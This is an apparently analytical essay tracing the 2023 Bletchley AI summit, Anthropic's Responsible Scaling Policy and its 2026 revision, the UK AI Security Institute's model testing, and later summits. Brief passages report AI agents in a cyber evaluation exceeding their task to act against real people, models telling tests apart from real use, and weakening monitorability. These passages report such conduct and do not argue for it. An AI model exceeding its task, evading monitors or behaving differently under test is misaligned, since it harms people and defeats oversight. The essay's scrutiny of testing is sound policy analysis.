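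Mowshowitz called this a huge step in the right direction. He agreed with Christiano that the main question was whether RSPs would make good regulation easier or harder, and he did not claim to know the answer. Amodei had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, which Mowshowitz thought was too much effort to dismiss as cheap talk. Yet he ended by saying that until the companies kept their promises, it was "ultimately all cheap talk". He seems to have meant that the work showed sincerity but the promises were still untested.

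Events since then have partly supported Amodei. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) describes such company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. But governments have mostly adopted the requirement to write and publish a framework. The if-then commitment to pause, which set RSPs apart from ordinary corporate policies, remained voluntary.

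Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had led the 2023 review, later suspected that the critics had also been right. He argued in 2026 that Anthropic and its staff had used the firmness of their promises to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to stricter regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the purpose had been to show that if-then rules worked, so that governments would adopt them. This is hard to settle without knowing what governments would otherwise have done.

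### Whether the companies paid their debts

More companies now have safety policies. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai among the signatories. About half met the deadline. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' frameworks, and by December 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published policies.

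Mowshowitz worried about what companies would do when their promises became hard to keep, and Anthropic provided the clearest test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), published that May, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

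Anthropic's explanation is unusually candid. The company had expected its thresholds to give clear answers, but its models passed the quick biology tests and it still could not show that the risk was actually high. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to implement. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found protecting weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Although the company had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the higher safety levels were still "largely undefined". It had therefore largely not kept its promise on ASL-4, the one promise with something like a deadline.

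Anthropic also wrote that the RSP had pushed it to build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, and that the ASL-3 safeguards had proved feasible at reasonable cost. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, defended the change in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had advocated for the new version, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments.

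Mowshowitz had objected to such an exception in 2023. He argued that if every company may point to a more reckless rival, all of them can go ahead. A company that felt forced to race should have to break its policy openly and accept the consequences. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (1 April 2026), he thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before the promise fell due. But he thought the company had broken promises that people had relied on, in some cases when deciding where to work. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. "The experiment is over," Mowshowitz wrote. Kaplan also said that Anthropic would do as well as its competitors or better if they were all acting responsibly, and Mowshowitz replied with his 2023 line that reality does not grade on a curve.

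Two days later, Mowshowitz went through the new version in detail. It replaced the safety levels with a requirement for "strong" arguments that a model was safe, and Anthropic would judge the strength of its own arguments. It dropped the tests at fixed increases in effective compute. It also dropped the arrangements for affording a pause, which he had singled out for praise in 2023. In return, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls public goals "rather than" hard commitments, and a report on its overall risks every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April and July.

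Mowshowitz was right in 2023 about where Anthropic's policy was weak, and the company has since conceded much of this. Thomas admitted that he and other employees had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they were, which he said "reflected pretty poor judgement". But few of the critics wanted Anthropic to stop solely because it had once said it would. Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and that abandoning it was correct, but also that people who break promises should be held to account even when breaking them is right.

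In August 2026, OpenAI, which Mowshowitz had criticised for committing to nothing, paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its security and monitoring. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its largest planned training run "remains on hold". The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (2026) describes the slowdown as OpenAI's safety framework taking effect, since the model was approaching the framework's highest level of cyber risk. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, but the article cautioned that market pressure would affect how long such efforts last.

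Two weeks is a short pause, and a company that pauses voluntarily can decide to resume. Still, the pause is more than any of the 2023 documents had produced by themselves. It also fits the view Mowshowitz had reached that April, when he had "a lot more hope" for a company taking a particular stand now than for one promising to take it later.

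## Government testing and the promise of further summits

The companies' safety policies depended on tests that the companies mostly ran themselves. The British government wanted to run its own tests and hoped the promised summits would get other governments to do the same.

### From Taskforce to institute

Britain already had a small team for this, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which its chair, Ian Hogarth, called "a start-up inside government". When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. By the eve of the summit, when the Taskforce was 18 weeks old, Hogarth counted 150 years of combined research experience, up from 50 years seven weeks earlier. He had hired Jade Leung from OpenAI and partnered with Apollo Research, which tests language models for deceptive behaviour.

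A total like this measures hiring (thirty people with five years' experience each would reach it) and is little evidence of results. Mowshowitz thought the team sounded very strong, given government salaries and rules. He wondered whether it could show enough progress to keep its political support, and whether it would then act on things that matter.

Sunak settled the question of support, at least for a while, by turning the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies praised the plan, and Mowshowitz remarked, "So they welcome it, then." A LessWrong commenter was more enthusiastic and considered the institute as important as the declaration and the promised summits, because it planned to test whether models could copy themselves or deceive people. Mowshowitz gave the institute little attention, which looks like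 a mistake now that it has been testing models for three years.

After the summit, Hogarth announced four breakthroughs:

1. a global consensus on risk, in the Bletchley Declaration;
2. an agreement by the leading companies to let governments test their next models before and after release;
3. partnerships on testing with Singapore and with the United States, which was setting up a sister institute;
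4. two more summits, in South Korea and France.

Mowshowitz accepted all four breakthroughs on Hogarth's list as "modest wins", but his objections to Lennart Heim's checklist apply to most of them too. The declaration mostly raised awareness, and the partnerships were with friendly governments, which he considered the easy part. Only the second breakthrough would have changed what a company had to do before releasing a model.

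### The safety-testing statement

That breakthrough came from a session on the summit's last day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Britain and the European Union, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI. China had signed the declaration the day before but was not in this group.

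The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. The governments accepted an "increasing role" in ensuring that someone outside the company evaluates a model before and after release. They planned to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results with other countries where it was safe. But no company promised in the text to hand over a model, wait for the results or act on them.

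British officials described the outcome in stronger terms. In its chair's summary, the UK Government wrote that the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and it welcomed commitments to allow testing before release. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Sunak called the outcome "a historic agreement" and said that companies should not mark their own homework.

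Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, found that the deal gave few details. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised Britain "early or priority access" in June, and Sunak did not explain what was new. He also did not say whether governments would receive a model's weights or only be able to send it questions. Testers who have the weights can also study a model's inner workings.

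So Hogarth claimed more than the published text supports. The companies may well have promised more in conversation, since none of them publicly contradicted him or Sunak. But nobody published the terms, so it was later hard to show that a company had broken them.

Mowshowitz called one "session output from 2 November" "highly content-free" without naming it, and two documents fit. One is a thin set of roundtable chairs' summaries from that day, in which ministers recorded that AI can help tackle fraud and support translation, and that countries should learn from each other. The other, more likely target is the testing statement, because its full title includes the words "session outcomes" and it covers a single session. If he meant the testing statement, he dismissed the document behind Hogarth's second breakthrough, then accepted the breakthrough as a win later in the same post. The dismissal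 was fair to the companies but a little harsh on the governments, which had at least accepted that safety testing was partly their job.

### What access the institute obtained

By February 2024, the two sides were publicly disputing the terms of their agreement. China Daily, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that people close to the companies had stressed that the companies had no legal obligation to change or delay a product because of the institute's tests. They also wanted the institute to work faster. Hogarth answered that companies had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released".

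That spring, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the institute before release and that only Google DeepMind had, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta said that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

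Clegg's excuse was better than it sounds. In the testing statement, each government took responsibility for evaluations of models "developed within their countries". Most of the leading companies are American, so on a literal reading, the US government was responsible for testing their models.

AISI gave a more cheerful account, reporting that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. But Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a committee of MPs found the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release. The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused access. The MPs considered a refusal a breach of the Bletchley agreement, but a breach would be difficult to prove from the published text.

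Access improved later that year. Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that the institute had tested 16 models by November 2024, one of them from OpenAI, although it still had no statutory powers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the government published in December 2025, said the institute had studied more than 30 systems. These totals don't show how many models the institute had access to before their public release, and its April 2024 exercise used models that were already publicly available.

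Voluntary access can also lapse. In 2025, *Time* reported that Google DeepMind, the one company that Politico had found cooperating, did not give the institute its Gemini 2.5 Pro model until after its release.

The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit, and said that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and leave aside bias and freedom of speech. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June. The British institute kept testing dangerous capabilities and made new agreements with Australia and Germany in 2026, so Hogarth's third breakthrough has grown somewhat. But it still relies on persuasion to influence how companies build AI. It said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, in October 2026, that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

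### The limits of testing

Kanjun Qiu, the company founder whose thread Mowshowitz quoted in full, reported that many people at the summit leaned on evaluations as the key to safety. Researchers there raised practical problems:

- Evaluations are static, while in real use a model is often just one step in a longer process.
- It is hard to write tests that cover many of the risks.
- Test tasks do not scale to the unusual cases that come up in the real world.

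Mowshowitz replied that evaluations are "a key component of any realistic strategy" but not a complete one. He declined to give his reasons in that post.

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning and block anything harmful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, call a system monitorable to the extent that such a monitor can catch it misbehaving. In AISI's pre-deployment tests, they found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, explains that someone has to be able to track what agents do in use because developers cannot yet guarantee that AI systems will always behave as intended. A model can pass its tests and still misbehave later, and monitors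 may then be less able to catch it.

That report also shows the value of government testing. An outside body examined unreleased models and published an unwelcome finding, which is roughly what Hogarth had promised in 2023.

Qiu also noticed that participants hardly mentioned AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own over many steps. Qiu guessed that agents were then too mediocre for officials to imagine what better ones would mean. Mowshowitz called the omission "an unfortunate oversight", especially for people relying on evaluations, because he saw no plausible future in which AI kept improving and agents did not become ubiquitous.

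The institute's own experience showed that he was right. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken "sustained action against real people". It had given them internet access to imitate the tools a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they ran. It resumed most of the work around the end of September. Nobody at Bletchley seems to have planned for the possibility that a test could itself be dangerous.

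The campaign group PauseAI had a different objection. It saw testing before release as a step in the right direction, but argued that governments would ultimately need rules that apply before training. A test just before release comes too late if someone has already stolen the model, or if it has already caused harm inside the company. Governments at Bletchley discussed testing early in training but left the idea for later summits. By October 2026 the institute was writing that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". This is close to PauseAI's argument, though the institute drew a milder conclusion, proposing better technical practice.

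Qiu was surprised by the general agreement that developers should be liable for at least some of what people do with their models. Mowshowitz strongly agreed and regretted that Biden's executive order had left liability out. He thought that, ideally, insurers would become safety regulators in practice. A company that could show its model was safe would pay lower premiums, and somebody would have to take responsibility for every model.

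However, a court can award damages only if people survive to claim them, and no insurer could pay for an existential disaster. Mowshowitz conceded this in 2025, writing that he trusts liability law where people can correct their errors, but that with AI "at some point" they no longer can. The agreement Qiu described has also produced little in Europe, where the EU decided in early 2025 to withdraw its planned AI liability directive.

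### Bengio's report

Mowshowitz joked that a government commissioning a report on the state of the science "would be the opposite of news" if Yoshua Bengio were not chairing it. All the countries at the summit supported the report. Bengio's group wrote an interim version for the Seoul summit and published the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025.

Knott (2025), in *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, notes that the report was meant to inform the discussion at the Paris summit, but that this "didn't happen". According to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, people discussed it in a small hotel room away from the summit. The second edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit. In it, the scientists warned that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

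The report has therefore outlasted the summits' focus on its subject. It gives governments a common account of the evidence, but it could never make them act on that evidence.

### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

Mowshowitz's original reason for calling Bletchley a success was the promise of two more summits, and governments kept that promise. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders met online and ministers met in person. The ten countries and the EU from the testing session agreed to link their safety institutes in a network, and companies made their commitments on safety frameworks.

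Mowshowitz called his account of France's February 2025 AI Action Summit *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. He wrote that the earlier summits had been perhaps the most promising route to international coordination on AI safety, and that this one was "centrally coordination against AI Safety". He concluded that the summit process was finished, writing "It's over." He had tried to write that one bad summit need not end the project, but found that he no longer believed it.

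The final statement was only part of his reason. He could have accepted a weak text, as he had at Bletchley, but he was more alarmed that the American government now rejected the premise. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". By Mowshowitz's account, the American delegation demanded that the statement leave out the gravest risks, then refused to sign it anyway because of its language about inclusion. Britain did not sign either, for what Mowshowitz thought was the right reason. A spokesman for the prime minister said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

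People who welcomed the change of direction made two different arguments. Vance argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that governments should be suspicious when dominant companies ask for safety rules, because such rules may protect them from smaller rivals. Others wanted more public control of AI but cared about different harms. Anne Bouverot, the French envoy who organised the summit, opened it with sustainability, jobs and public infrastructure, and the researcher Kate Crawford was glad to see those problems raised from the start. The Oxford academics who preferred Paris to Bletchley had similar reasons. Crawford was less happy by the end, and described a rupture between those who wanted expansion without guard rails and those who wanted oversight.

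Vance's point about dominant companies is a reasonable general warning. Mowshowitz pointed out in reply that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had all strongly opposed the relevant regulations and, as far as he knew, opposed them even more in private. He dealt less well with the argument about lost benefits, which he mostly called madness. The best reply in his post is a quotation from Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles wanted governments to let people build fusion plants and most other new technology quickly, because "most technologies fail in survivable ways". Vance's approach suits such technologies, but whether it suits AI depends on whether an existential disaster is a real possibility, which Vance did not argue against.

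"It's over" also sounds more final than the rest of the post. Mowshowitz had given up on the summits as a steady path from talk to action, but near the end he wrote that he did not think "all future international cooperation dead", and that governments could still change course, "potentially in quite a hurry". He expected more capable systems, and probably some disasters, to force governments to face the problem.

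India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in Delhi in February 2026. The series had already continued beyond the promise that Mowshowitz relied on, but a promise to meet again guarantees little about the agenda, since only Bletchley, of the four summits, had "safety" in its title.

### The Paris Call

Safety returned to the agenda in November 2026, when Emmanuel Macron hosted talks outside the summit series. Mowshowitz had accused him the year before of selling out humanity "for thirty pieces of silver". About 50 people took part, in Paris and online, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of the major AI companies. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) lists the priorities as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

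Governments and companies signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November. The signatories say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised shutdown mechanisms and, "where appropriate", outside testing. The French safety group CeSIA said that the call lacked teeth, and it contains no deadlines or common limits on risk.

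Mowshowitz was right that governments might return to the subject quickly. But the United States and China, which had both signed at Bletchley, did not join the Paris Call, nor did Google and Meta. The promises on shutdown and incident alerts are more specific than anything in the 2023 testing statement, but the promise on testing has the same kind of loophole as that statement. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain hopes to bring international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027.
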